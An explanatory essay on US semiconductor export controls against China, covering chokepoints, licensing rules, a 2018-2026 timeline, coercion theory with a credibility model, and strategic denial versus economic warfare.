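# Coercion and Strategic Denial as Aims of Semiconductor Export Controls

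## Chip export controls and the chokepoints behind them

Semiconductor export controls are government rules that restrict foreign sales of advanced computer chips and of the machines, software and know-how used to make them. A state may use these controls against a rival for coercion, intending to lift them once the rival changes its behaviour, or for strategic denial, intending to keep them in place whatever the rival does.

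The United States has tightened its controls on chip exports to China since 2018. At first it aimed them mostly at individual companies, such as the telecommunications firm Huawei, and in October 2022 it extended them to the whole country. Advanced chips run supercomputers and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the same hardware is used for commerce, scientific research, weapons design and surveillance. China's government calls the controls "technological bullying" and accuses the United States of overstretching the idea of national security. In December 2022 it opened a dispute over them at the World Trade Organization, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a 2023 note in the *American Journal of International Law*.

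### Chips, tools and the firms that make them

A chip is a small piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon, that can hold billions of tiny switches called transistors. To make one, a factory, or "fab", coats a thin silicon wafer, exposes it to ultraviolet light to transfer a pattern, and etches the pattern into the surface. The process can take two months and thousands of steps, and the fab then slices the wafer into chips. Logic chips calculate and memory chips store data. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process, or "node", with a figure in nanometres. A smaller figure means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area.

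An AI accelerator is a logic chip that performs many simple calculations at once, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US firm Nvidia: the H100 and H200, the newer Blackwell generation, and the H20, a reduced version designed for China. AMD is a US competitor, and Huawei sells its own Ascend line. Since 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers US export controls, has rated such chips by two figures (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). Total processing performance is essentially the chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Performance density relates that figure to the chip's area, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by using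 several small chips instead of one large one.

An accelerator can process data only as fast as memory supplies it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the accelerator in the same package and exchanges data with it over thousands of connections. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung are leading makers of HBM. Some experts consider HBM a key obstacle to China's production of advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend.

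Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can print very fine features, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser lines, but a fab can produce much finer features by exposing the same layer several times ("multi-patterning"), at a higher cost. A control on EUV alone therefore leaves China a way to make advanced chips. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, judged that China's several hundred DUV machines could print millions of high-end logic chips in 2026.

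Engineers use chip-design software, or electronic design automation (EDA), to lay out and check circuits far too large to draw by hand. The US firms Synopsys and Cadence are among its main suppliers. A company without its own fab, such as Nvidia, designs its chips in this software and sends the finished files to a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan.

No country has every stage of the chip supply chain. US firms are strong in accelerators, design software and several kinds of factory equipment. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other equipment that advanced fabs need, and the chain also includes the Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean firms already named. When the 2022 controls came out, the United States fabricated only about 12 per cent of the world's chips and none of the most advanced, so its power over the trade came from what it sold to fabs in other countries.

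High costs keep the number of suppliers small. A fab costs billions of dollars, and a single machine inside it can cost more than a hundred million. *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis of the 2022 controls by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that a self-sufficient national supply chain would cost any country $1 trillion. Even Taiwan and South Korea, the most successful latecomers, did not build one. They bought their equipment and materials from abroad and learned by producing in volume, with foreign suppliers' engineers on site in their fabs.

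A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot soon replace. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a state needs something close to a monopoly to have one, not just a leading position. He puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips at more than 85 per cent, and China's share of the refining of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, at roughly 90 per cent. Market share is an imperfect guide to a chokepoint's strength because it reflects what buyers choose while they are free to choose. The strength depends on what they could switch to after a cut-off, and how soon.

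### Weaponized interdependence

The usual theory of how such positions become a source of state power comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). Farrell and Newman argued that economic networks grow lopsided, whereas earlier writers had tended to expect global trade to spread power around by making everyone depend on everyone else. Newcomers to a network connect to the participants who already have the most connections, because that is cheaper and more useful, and eventually a few hubs carry most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with legal authority over one can use it for other purposes.

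A state can exploit a network hub in two ways. The "panopticon effect" is the ability to learn about an adversary by watching what passes through the hub. The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to limit or penalise other parties' use of it. Both require jurisdiction over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies capable of giving orders to the firms that run it. Two cases test the argument. SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment messages between some 11,000 financial institutions, gave the United States and its European allies both effects, so long as they agreed. The internet gave the United States only the panopticon effect, since it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states out of the network. Where hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

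Chips were not among the article's cases, and it mentions supply chains only in passing. Chips also fit the theory less neatly than payment messages do. Farrell and Newman distinguish their account from the older idea of bilateral dependence, in which one state relies on another for a good and has no substitute. A Chinese purchase of Nvidia's GPUs looks rather like bilateral dependence. The network element appears further up the supply chain, where a Taiwanese fab that sells to a Chinese customer depends on American tools. This gives the US government a way to intervene in a sale between two foreign companies.

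The framework covers both coercing a rival and cutting it off. Farrell and Newman write that a state can use a hub to "choke off economic and information flows" and, separately, to "compel policy change, and deter unwanted actions". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defined the concept by the bargaining advantage that a state gains from its position, which suits coercion better than a cut-off meant to be permanent. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares the controls on China with those of the Cold War, takes the theory to cover both coercing adversaries and withholding key capabilities from them. The theory explains the means, but a state that holds a chokepoint still has to decide what to use it for.

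A state that uses chokepoints against others may also face them. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, Farrell and Newman wrote that the United States, after two decades of using chokepoints unilaterally, had to defend itself against powers with chokepoints of their own. China's hold on rare earths is the obvious example.

### How a US control works

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress delegated to the president broad authority over "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Unlike its predecessors, the act has no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). BIS implements the act through regulations.

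A control begins with a licence requirement. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control. An exporter looks up the item, then checks the destination, the customer and the intended use, any of which can make a licence necessary. The exporter applies to BIS, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application and have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. Disagreements go up through two committees to a board of cabinet secretaries, and from there to the president. The rules allow 90 days for everything short of the president's decision, but applications can take longer. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports a March 2026 survey of semiconductor and information technology companies in which 56 per cent had average waits of more than 180 days.

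Exporters must apply for a licence under the licence requirement, and officials decide the application under a separate licensing policy. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) reports that some lawyers describe the presumption as "effectively barring" exports. BIS stated in October 2023, however, that it could still approve individual cases. The government can thus allow or block a trade without changing the licence requirement. It did this in January 2026, when BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for customers in China.

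Applicants can appeal a refusal, and one possible ground is "foreign availability", meaning that the item is readily obtainable from a non-US source in sufficient quantity and comparable quality. Congress has told the government to consider this since 1969. The provision reflects the chokepoint idea, because a control on something that others also sell takes business from American exporters without cutting off the buyer's supply.

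The Entity List restricts exports to named foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them specified items, including some that other buyers in the same country can get without one. CSIS counts an average of 10 Chinese companies added each year from 2014 to 2018, 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*, a law firm's review, found no additions in the first half of 2026.

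A list of names is weak because companies can reorganise. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved some research teams with it. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers. In September 2025 BIS tried to close such gaps with an "Affiliates Rule", which extended restrictions on a listed company to any firm in which it held 50 per cent or more. BIS later suspended the rule.

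The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad. Under the ordinary rule, a foreign-made item falls under US regulations if American content makes up more than a minimal share of it, but a chip from a Taiwanese fab may have none. The foreign direct product rule is based instead on how an item was made. BIS can require a licence for the sale of an item that is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of equipment that is itself such a product. So when a Chinese company sends an accelerator design to a fab in Taiwan, and the fab makes the chip with American equipment, the fab may need a US licence to ship it to China.

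BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in 2020, to advanced computing chips for China in October 2022, and to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024. According to CSIS, BIS asserted authority over ASML's machines until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls. Washington wants its allies to adopt their own controls because Dutch and Japanese firms could in principle develop equipment without US technology, and the rule would not cover sales of it. FDD (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, describes a proposal in Congress that would give allied governments 150 days to show progress on tighter controls before the Commerce Department applied the rule.

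### Who can change the controls

Most of these controls are agency rules, which a president can have issued, amended or withdrawn without a vote in Congress. BIS can put a rule into force on the day it is published and take comments afterwards. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing anything. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, shows how easily a new administration can abandon a published rule. The Biden administration issued it in its last days, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

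Congress could remove some of this discretion by writing controls into law. In November 2026 lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip-export bills (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three to the annual defence bill, including one that would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). None of the bills had become law by then.

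### Main measures, 2018 to 2026

- April 2018: BIS bars US suppliers from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm; it lifts the ban in July.
- August 2018: The Export Control Reform Act becomes law.
- October 2022: BIS restricts China's access to advanced chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: BIS extends the controls to chips designed to fall just below the 2022 limits.
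- December 2024: BIS adds country-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory and puts 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule.
- April 2025: BIS requires a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 to China.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and requires licences for chip-design software.
- July 2025: BIS withdraws the requirement for chip-design software.
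- August 2025: The government clears H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.
- September 2025: BIS issues the Affiliates Rule.
- Autumn 2025: The United States and China agree a truce in South Korea and suspend some of their measures.
- January 2026: BIS allows case-by-case review of H200 sales to China, and the president sets a 25 per cent tariff on such chips.
- November 2026: BIS requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant remote computing power to Chinese companies.

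## Why coercion needs a credible promise as well as a threat

Coercion is the use of threatened or actual harm to make a target choose to change its behaviour. The target suffers the harm, or goes on suffering it, only if it refuses. The standard account comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who contrasted coercion with brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). A state that uses brute force takes what it wants unless the opponent is strong enough to stop it, whereas a state that uses coercion has to influence the opponent's wishes and fears so that the opponent hands the thing over.

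The same act can serve either denial or coercion. Schelling uses prison as one example. A government that wants to stop criminals from offending by confining them succeeds by locking up many, but if it wants the fear of prison to deter crime, it succeeds when it has to lock up few. Export controls can also serve either purpose, so the number of chips kept out of a country measures success only when the aim is denial.

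For coercion to work, the victim has to know what the coercer wants and believe that giving it will end or prevent the pain. Schelling remarked that the prospect of certain death may stun a man but leaves him no choice. The two sides must also have some interests in common. If the coercer values the victim's pain above anything the victim could offer, it will keep inflicting that pain. This matters for trade in strategic goods, because a government that counts a rival's loss of computing power as a gain in itself has less reason to stop when the rival complies. The threatened harm can also be something other than suffering. In what the political scientist Robert Pape calls coercion by denial, a state changes an opponent's mind by showing that the opponent's military plan will fail.

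### Deterrence and compellence

Every coercive threat carries a promise, stated or implied, that the coercer will spare a target that complies. This promise is usually called assurance. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, Schelling gave the example of a guard who says "One more step and I shoot". The threat can deter only if the listener also takes it to mean "And if you stop I won't".

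Deterrence is coercion that keeps a target from doing something. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for coercion that makes a target do or undo something. A state trying to deter can set up its threat and wait, indefinitely if the threat works, while a state trying to compel has to make the first move and set a deadline. A state trying to compel often has to start the punishment and keep it up until the target acts, since starting may be the only way to show that it is serious.

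Promises are harder to believe in compellence than in deterrence. A deterrer shows that it keeps its promise each day that the other side stays back and is not attacked. A state that orders its opponent to retreat a mile has no such record, and the opponent may reasonably wonder whether a demand for a second mile will follow. "Go back" is also a vaguer demand than "stop where you are" because it leaves open how far. Pauly (2025) points out in *The Art of Coercion* that sanctions add a practical difficulty. A state that has threatened force keeps its promise by doing nothing, but a state that has already imposed sanctions must act to lift them.

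A cut-off of supplies can still compel. In June 1945 French troops under General de Gaulle were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and France meant to annex it. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended entirely on them, and according to Schelling the message worked. Truman had advantages that few coercers have. Anyone could see whether the French had left the valley, and the United States did not want to keep an ally's army short of supplies afterwards.

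A chip control that is already in force can compel in the same way if the government that imposed it is willing to lift it in return for concessions. The US government has traded some of its controls like this, including the 2025 licence requirement for chip-design software.

### The target's choice

Simple algebra shows how much the promise matters. Suppose a state faces a control and a demand. Let *k* be the harm from the control and *d* the harm from meeting the demand. Let *t* be the chance that the coercer applies the control if the target defies it, and *a* the chance that the coercer withholds the control if the target complies. For a control already in force, *t* is the chance that it stays in place after defiance, and *a* is the chance that the coercer lifts it after compliance.

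Defiance has an expected cost of *tk*. Compliance costs *d* for certain, plus (1 − *a*)*k* for the risk that the control comes anyway. The target complies when compliance is cheaper:

*d* + (1 − *a*)*k* < *tk*, which rearranges to *d* < (*t* + *a* − 1)*k*.

The right-hand side is the most the coercer can extract. The table shows this maximum for a credible threat (*t* = 0.9) at two levels of harm. The numbers are hypothetical.

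| Chance that the coercer spares a compliant target (*a*) | Ceiling on the concession, *k* = 100 | Ceiling on the concession, *k* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a target believes there is a 90% chance that a coercer will impose a harm of 100 if it refuses a demand, and a 90% chance that the coercer will withhold that harm if it complies. The coercer can then obtain a concession worth up to 80 to the target. If the target's belief in the promise falls to 20%, the limit drops to 10, and at 10% it drops to zero. Doubling the harm doubles the limit, but no amount of harm gives the coercer leverage unless the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. Above that point, a 10-point increase in belief in the promise raises the limit by as much as a 10-point increase in belief in the threat.

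If a government intends to keep a control in place whatever its rival does, *t* is close to one and *a* is close to zero. A rival that understands this may make no concessions, even if the control does it enormous damage.

Ransomware comes close to this extreme. In May 2017 the WannaCry virus locked the files on some 230,000 computers, and the attackers demanded $300 to $600 to release each victim's data. The harm had already happened, so nobody could doubt the threat, and the price was low. But the attackers made little effort to restore the files of those who paid. Pauly reports that only about 300 victims had paid after a week. Some of the others may have had backups, so doubt about the promise was probably not the only reason so few paid.

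The inequality is a considerable simplification. Both probabilities are the target's beliefs, which may be mistaken. A coercer may also lift a control only in part, in which case *a* is better read as the share of the harm that compliance removes. The harm *k* also shrinks over time if the target finds other suppliers, which reduces the most that the coercer can demand.

### Power and restraint

A coercer's strength affects the credibility of its threats and promises in opposite ways. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro note in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that a powerful state is more likely to win a fight and therefore more likely to carry out a threat. The same strength lets it make a new demand after the target gives in. More power should thus raise *t* and lower *a*, and the theory does not predict which effect will be larger.

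They expect a strong state to do better if it has a reputation for keeping its bargains and making no further demands on those who complied. Such a reputation for restraint should make its promises more believable without weakening its threats. They cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen's account of the Korean War as an example of a state lacking this reputation. In October 1950, American forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. According to Christensen, this convinced Mao Zedong that the United States had aggressive aims, and he dismissed its later promises of restraint. The United States was trying to deter China at the time, so a weak promise can ruin deterrence as well.

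Cebul and colleagues tested the theory in March 2018 with an online survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. Experts in the scenario explain that this means provocations against US forces in the East China Sea.

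The researchers randomly varied two facts. Participants read that either the United States or China had military superiority in the region. They also read that China and Vietnam had agreed in 2020 to divide another group of islands, and that China had then either pressed Vietnam for more or kept to the agreement for five years. Participants then rated how likely China was to act if the United States refused, how likely it was to keep contesting the US presence if the United States gave in, and how firmly Washington should resist.

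Chinese superiority made the threat more credible by 0.40 points on a five-point scale and the promise less credible by 0.18. A record of restraint made the promise more credible by 0.34 points and had no detectable effect on the credibility of the threat. It also reduced participants' willingness to resist by 0.29 points on a four-point scale, or about 13 per cent by the researchers' estimate.

Chinese power also reduced willingness to resist, by 0.18 points, so strength helped the coercer on balance in this scenario. Cebul and colleagues suggest it might not always help. The typical participant thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for that belief to rise. If a target is already sure the threat will be carried out, more power might do little except make the promise less credible. A country already under export controls is in roughly that position.

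These effects are modest, as neither power nor restraint alone accounted for as much as 4 per cent of the variation in any of the three answers. The experiment is good evidence for the direction of the effects, because participants were randomly assigned a version to read, but it is weaker evidence about how governments behave. Members of the public had nothing at stake, and they learned of China's record from a few lines about a single episode. The researchers argue that officials think further ahead than the public and so should care at least as much about promises. They found similar results among the participants who most resembled policymakers, but this still means inferring how officials behave from the answers of ordinary citizens.

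The sample also limits how far the study's findings apply to chip controls. The study shows how Americans judge a Chinese promise, and Chinese officials may judge American promises quite differently. The threat was military and the promise concerned future pressure, so no participant had to judge whether a foreign government would lift a restriction that was already causing harm.

### The assurance dilemma

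Pauly argues that the steps a coercer takes to make its threat more believable often make the matching promise less believable, a trade-off he calls the assurance dilemma. For example, a president who wants painful sanctions may need Congress to pass them and allies to join them. This makes the pain greater and more certain, but it also gives Congress and the allies a say in ending the sanctions. As an illustration, suppose that such a step raises *t* from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers *a* from 0.6 to 0.4. For a harm of 100, the ceiling on the concession falls from 40 to 30, even though the threat is stronger.

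Some coercers negotiate only to justify an attack they have already decided on. Even a sincere coercer may attach several demands to one punishment, so a target that meets one demand is still punished over the others. South Africa's government faced sanctions over apartheid while foreign governments were also pressing it about its nuclear weapons programme, and its leaders concluded that conceding on the weapons would bring no economic relief. A target may also fear that confessing will reveal more wrongdoing and invite harsher treatment. To address these problems, Pauly suggests that the coercer attach a separate punishment to each demand, keep those who might wreck a deal out of the talks, and show the target how much it already knows.

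Iraq in the 1990s is the starkest of his cases. It destroyed its banned weapons programmes after the Gulf War but never gave a full account of them, and its leaders came to believe that the sanctions would stay whatever they did. In a recorded meeting, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". For a leader who sees the choice that way, *a* is zero, and he would give something up by letting inspectors in and get nothing in return.

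The United States does not often offer assurances. Its National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain, by Pauly's count, an average of thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances. From 2009 to 2019, the Treasury office that runs financial sanctions added twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft to its lists as it removed. Most chip controls can be lifted without a vote in Congress, which makes them easier to lift than many of these sanctions. But the same president or the next one can reimpose them, so a target might believe that the controls will be lifted and still doubt that they will stay lifted. Pauly considers doubt about getting any relief the more serious obstacle to a deal, since a target that expects none has little reason to comply.

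### Libya, 1998 to 2011

Libya's surrender of its nuclear programme best illustrates the dilemma. Muammar Qaddafi's government had sought nuclear weapons since 1970 and supported terrorism, including the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. The United States and the United Nations imposed sanctions. In Pauly's account, Washington's real aim until 1998 was to remove Qaddafi, and no assurance could have made that acceptable to him.

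In August 1998 the United States and Britain separated their demands on Libya. They offered to end the UN sanctions if Libya surrendered two Lockerbie suspects for trial. US sanctions would remain until Libya gave up its weapons programmes. Libya handed the men over in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions.

The dispute over Libya's weapons took longer to settle. American threats became much more believable after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Qaddafi offered help against terrorism. But at about the same time, a Libyan official paid the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete uranium-enrichment plant. Secret talks about the weapons began in March 2003, shortly before the United States invaded Iraq. The invasion frightened Qaddafi but also made him suspect that a confession would be used to justify an attack on Libya. When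 his negotiators asked for security guarantees, the Americans and British replied that Libya had to disarm first.

The position changed in October, when American and British intelligence stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Some officials in Washington wanted to announce the seizure, but President Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, decided to keep it secret and confront the Libyans in private. Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam later said this discretion had persuaded his father that the two governments were not looking for a pretext. Libya let in a team of inspectors within two weeks. In November the negotiators presented a recording of Khan discussing the programme with a Libyan official, along with a personal message from Bush. By 12 December Libya had admitted its nuclear ambitions and surrendered its warhead designs.

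Two days later the world saw pictures of Saddam Hussein's capture. If Qaddafi had been acting only out of fear, this should have hurried him. Instead he hesitated and asked again for a promise that the United States would not try to overthrow him. Blair telephoned him and said that the United States and Britain would respond positively if he was open about the weapons, and on 19 December Libya renounced them.

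Members of the Bush administration gave a simpler explanation, that the Iraq war scared Qaddafi into giving up the programme. The order of events counts against the version that credits Saddam's capture, but Pauly's explanation has gaps too. Nobody knows what became of Libya's government records after the civil war of 2011, so much of the testimony comes from American and British participants. The seizure of the ship may also have shown Qaddafi that Western agencies had penetrated his supply network, which would have made the programme less likely to succeed and left him with less to lose by abandoning it. In the terms used above, *d* would have fallen at the same moment as *a* rose, and their effects cannot be separated in this case.

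The promise did not hold. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, but in 2011 American and British air power helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi. Accounts by people who took part in the White House discussions suggest the 2003 bargain hardly came up. North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. A bad record need not rule out later deals, though. Iran knew what had happened to Qaddafi and still accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. After the United States left that agreement in 2018 and reimposed the sanctions, Iran refused the larger concessions Washington demanded.

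### How often sanctions succeed

Scholars disagree widely about how often economic pressure works. The best-known count is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. The 1990 edition covered 115 cases since the First World War and classed 40 of them, about a third, as successes, including some in which the target met only part of the demand. Pape re-examined those 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted five, or about 4 per cent of all the cases. He argued that military force had settled 18 of the others and that in eight the target had never conceded.

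Success rates for threats in general, including military ones, also vary. Pauly cites estimates that US threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on the method of counting. In his own list of 21 attempts to stop nuclear programmes, 15 succeeded, or 71 per cent. He counts any nuclear concession as a success, even a temporary one, such as closing a facility or admitting inspectors.

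The disagreement is mostly about what to count. A target may do only part of what the coercer wanted, or do it for several reasons at once. Studies that begin with sanctions already in force also miss cases in which the threat alone worked, which may be the easiest successes. These figures can't be used as the odds that a chip control will change a rival's policy, but they do make it unsafe to assume that severe pressure will produce concessions if it lasts long enough.

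In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Daniel Drezner argued that whether a target gives way depends on how much future conflict it and the coercer expect. A government that expects more disputes with the coercer worries that conceding now will weaken it in the next one and mark it as a state that yields to pressure. Allies worry less about this. The coercer will also accept higher costs to hurt a rival than to hurt an ally. The paradox is that states are keenest to sanction their adversaries, who are the least likely to give in, while allies concede more but face sanctions less often.

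Pauly's list of nuclear cases fits this only loosely. South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection, gave way to American pressure. But adversaries also gave way, including Libya and, for a time, North Korea and Iran.

Drezner's explanation has different implications for the coercer than Pauly's. In the inequality, the expectation of conflict mainly raises *d*, the cost of complying, because the target loses future bargaining strength along with whatever it gives up. Even a fully credible promise to lift the sanctions would not remove that cost. Pauly's remedies address *a*, and a skilful coercer can use them even with an enemy. Both problems are likely to arise between serious rivals, and they get worse when the demand affects the target's military strength. A coercer in that position may have to ask for less as well as promise more convincingly.

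### Yielding without trust

Many bargaining theorists have assumed that the promise is largely credible without further assurance. Punishment usually hurts the punisher too, so a coercer that has got what it wanted has no reason to continue, and the target can rely on the coercer's interests instead of trusting its word. This argument has some force for export controls, which reduce the exporting country's sales and annoy its companies. It fails where the coercer also benefits from the harm, as a state may when it weakens a military rival. Pauly adds that governments are not single actors with fixed aims. A leader who wants to keep the promise may still lose control of the decision to a legislature, an ally or a successor.

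The objection does show that the word "trust" is used loosely. The target cares how likely the coercer is to spare it, and the coercer may do so for many reasons besides good faith. A target may think its opponent treacherous but also too busy, or too short of money, to continue.

Iran's response in 2003 is harder to reconcile with the view that assurance is essential. American troops had just overrun Iraq, and the Bush administration made no effort to reassure Tehran. Iran nevertheless suspended uranium enrichment, accepted tougher inspections and shut down the organisation that had been planning to build five nuclear warheads. Pauly concedes that the episode is largely inconsistent with his theory.

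He also points out that the concessions were limited. Iran secretly continued some of its weapons research and restarted enrichment within a few years. It also reportedly sent the United States an offer of wider talks. Its first request was that Washington stop supporting efforts to change Iran's political system, but Washington did not reply.

The inequality allows for this outcome. If the feared harm is ten times as great, *k* = 1,000, and the threat is nearly certain, *t* = 0.95, then even a poor promise of *a* = 0.1 is enough for a concession worth 50. These numbers are again illustrative. A frightened government can therefore make a small, reversible concession even if it has little faith in the coercer's promise. To obtain a large and permanent one, the coercer needs either a threat of much greater harm or a more credible promise.

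## What strategic denial is and why a state would choose it

Strategic denial means withholding a good to keep a rival's capability lower than it would otherwise be, whatever the rival does. It is the economic counterpart of what Schelling called brute force, because it succeeds if the rival ends up with less capability, even if the rival's government changes no policy. A state that keeps a rival short of chips for this purpose therefore does not need to make a threat or a promise believable.

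The comparison with force has a limit. An army that has taken a hill usually holds it, but a government that has cut off a buyer has to keep enforcing the cutoff while the buyer smuggles, looks for other sellers and learns to make the good at home.

The economic historian Mark Harrison, in *Key issues in economic warfare*, draws a similar line between coercive sanctions and "constraining" ones, which are unconditional and limit the target's resources. Harrison adds that a state can still threaten economic warfare to coerce. Before the American Civil War, Confederate leaders hoped that threatening to embargo raw cotton would deter the North and win British recognition.

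### Policies that resemble strategic denial

Several other policies withhold goods or make a rival's plans harder to carry out, and two of them have "denial" in their names. They differ in what the state wants to achieve.

| Policy | What the state wants | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic denial | A rival with less capability | The rival has less than it would otherwise have had |
| Coercion by denial | A rival that drops a military plan because it expects the plan to fail | The rival drops the plan |
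| Deterrence by denial | A rival that never attacks because it expects an attack to fail | No attack takes place |
| Punishment | A rival that changes its policy to escape harm to things it values | The rival changes its policy |
| Nonproliferation | Fewer states with a particular kind of weapon | No new state acquires the weapon |

Coercion by denial, Pape's term, is the form of coercion easiest to confuse with strategic denial because both can involve the same measures. Suppose a government is planning an invasion that depends on drones with imported chips. An exporter is using coercion if it stops selling the chips to convince that government that the invasion would fail, and would resume sales once the government gave up the plan. If the exporter would maintain the ban even then, it is practising strategic denial. The target cannot observe how the exporter would respond to a concession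 until it makes one.

States that pursue deterrence by denial usually build up their own defences. Weakening the attacker can also help, but deterrence works only if the attacker notices its weakness and holds back. Strategic denial requires neither. If a government overrates its army and attacks anyway, deterrence has failed, but an earlier embargo may still have left that army weaker.

Punishment can hurt a rival without weakening its military. For example, a ban on importing a rival's wine costs that country's winegrowers money but barely affects its armed forces.

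Nonproliferation often relies on export controls, but it usually includes a bargain. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they may share in civilian nuclear technology. The threshold is also fairly clear, since a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not. Strategic denial, by contrast, aims to preserve a lead over a particular rival that may already have the technology. China already designs AI chips and trains advanced models, so chip controls can affect the number and quality of its chips, but not whether it has AI.

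### Strategic embargo and economic warfare

A state that chooses denial has to decide how much trade to stop. In *Economic Containment* (1992), a history of Western controls on technology exports to the Soviet Union, Mastanduno distinguishes a strategic embargo from economic warfare. In a strategic embargo, a state withholds goods that would contribute directly to the rival's military strength. In economic warfare, it restricts trade much more broadly to weaken the whole economy that supports that strength.

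The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, where they agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, argued that it is misleading to call this embargo a sanction, because its members meant it to weaken Soviet military capability, not to change Soviet leaders' conduct. This claim may be too sweeping for the United States, which also used export controls as a broader weapon of foreign policy, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

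Førland's terms differ a little from Mastanduno's. He treats economic warfare as a continuum of policies for weakening the economic base of a rival's power. A strategic embargo is a tool that can serve that purpose or the narrower one of withholding mainly military goods. He also explains why an embargo is hard to keep narrow. A country that imports something it makes inefficiently can move workers and machines to other uses, including military ones. For example, a government that buys lorries abroad can convert its own lorry factory to make tanks. By this reasoning, almost any import helps a war effort, and in both world wars attempts to stop only strategic goods ended in embargoes on nearly everything.

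American officials faced the same choice over China in 1950. In November Troy Perkins, a State Department official who worked on Chinese affairs, wrote that an oil embargo and controls as strict as those on the Soviet Union did not "add up to a program of all-out American economic warfare". That would have required a general embargo, and he expected unilateral measures to have only a "marginal effect". ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* recounts that by December the United States had imposed a complete embargo on transshipments to China.

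CoCom's lists also tended to grow. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how US officials pressed for wider controls when they felt most threatened, as after the outbreak of the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, to undermine the Soviet "war economy". The Bucy Report of 1976, on which the Defense Department based a new list of critical technologies, shifted attention from finished products to the know-how for making them. It argued that even computers in commercial use merited control because they increased the "cultural preparedness" of the Soviets to exploit advanced technology, an argument that could apply to almost any modern industry.

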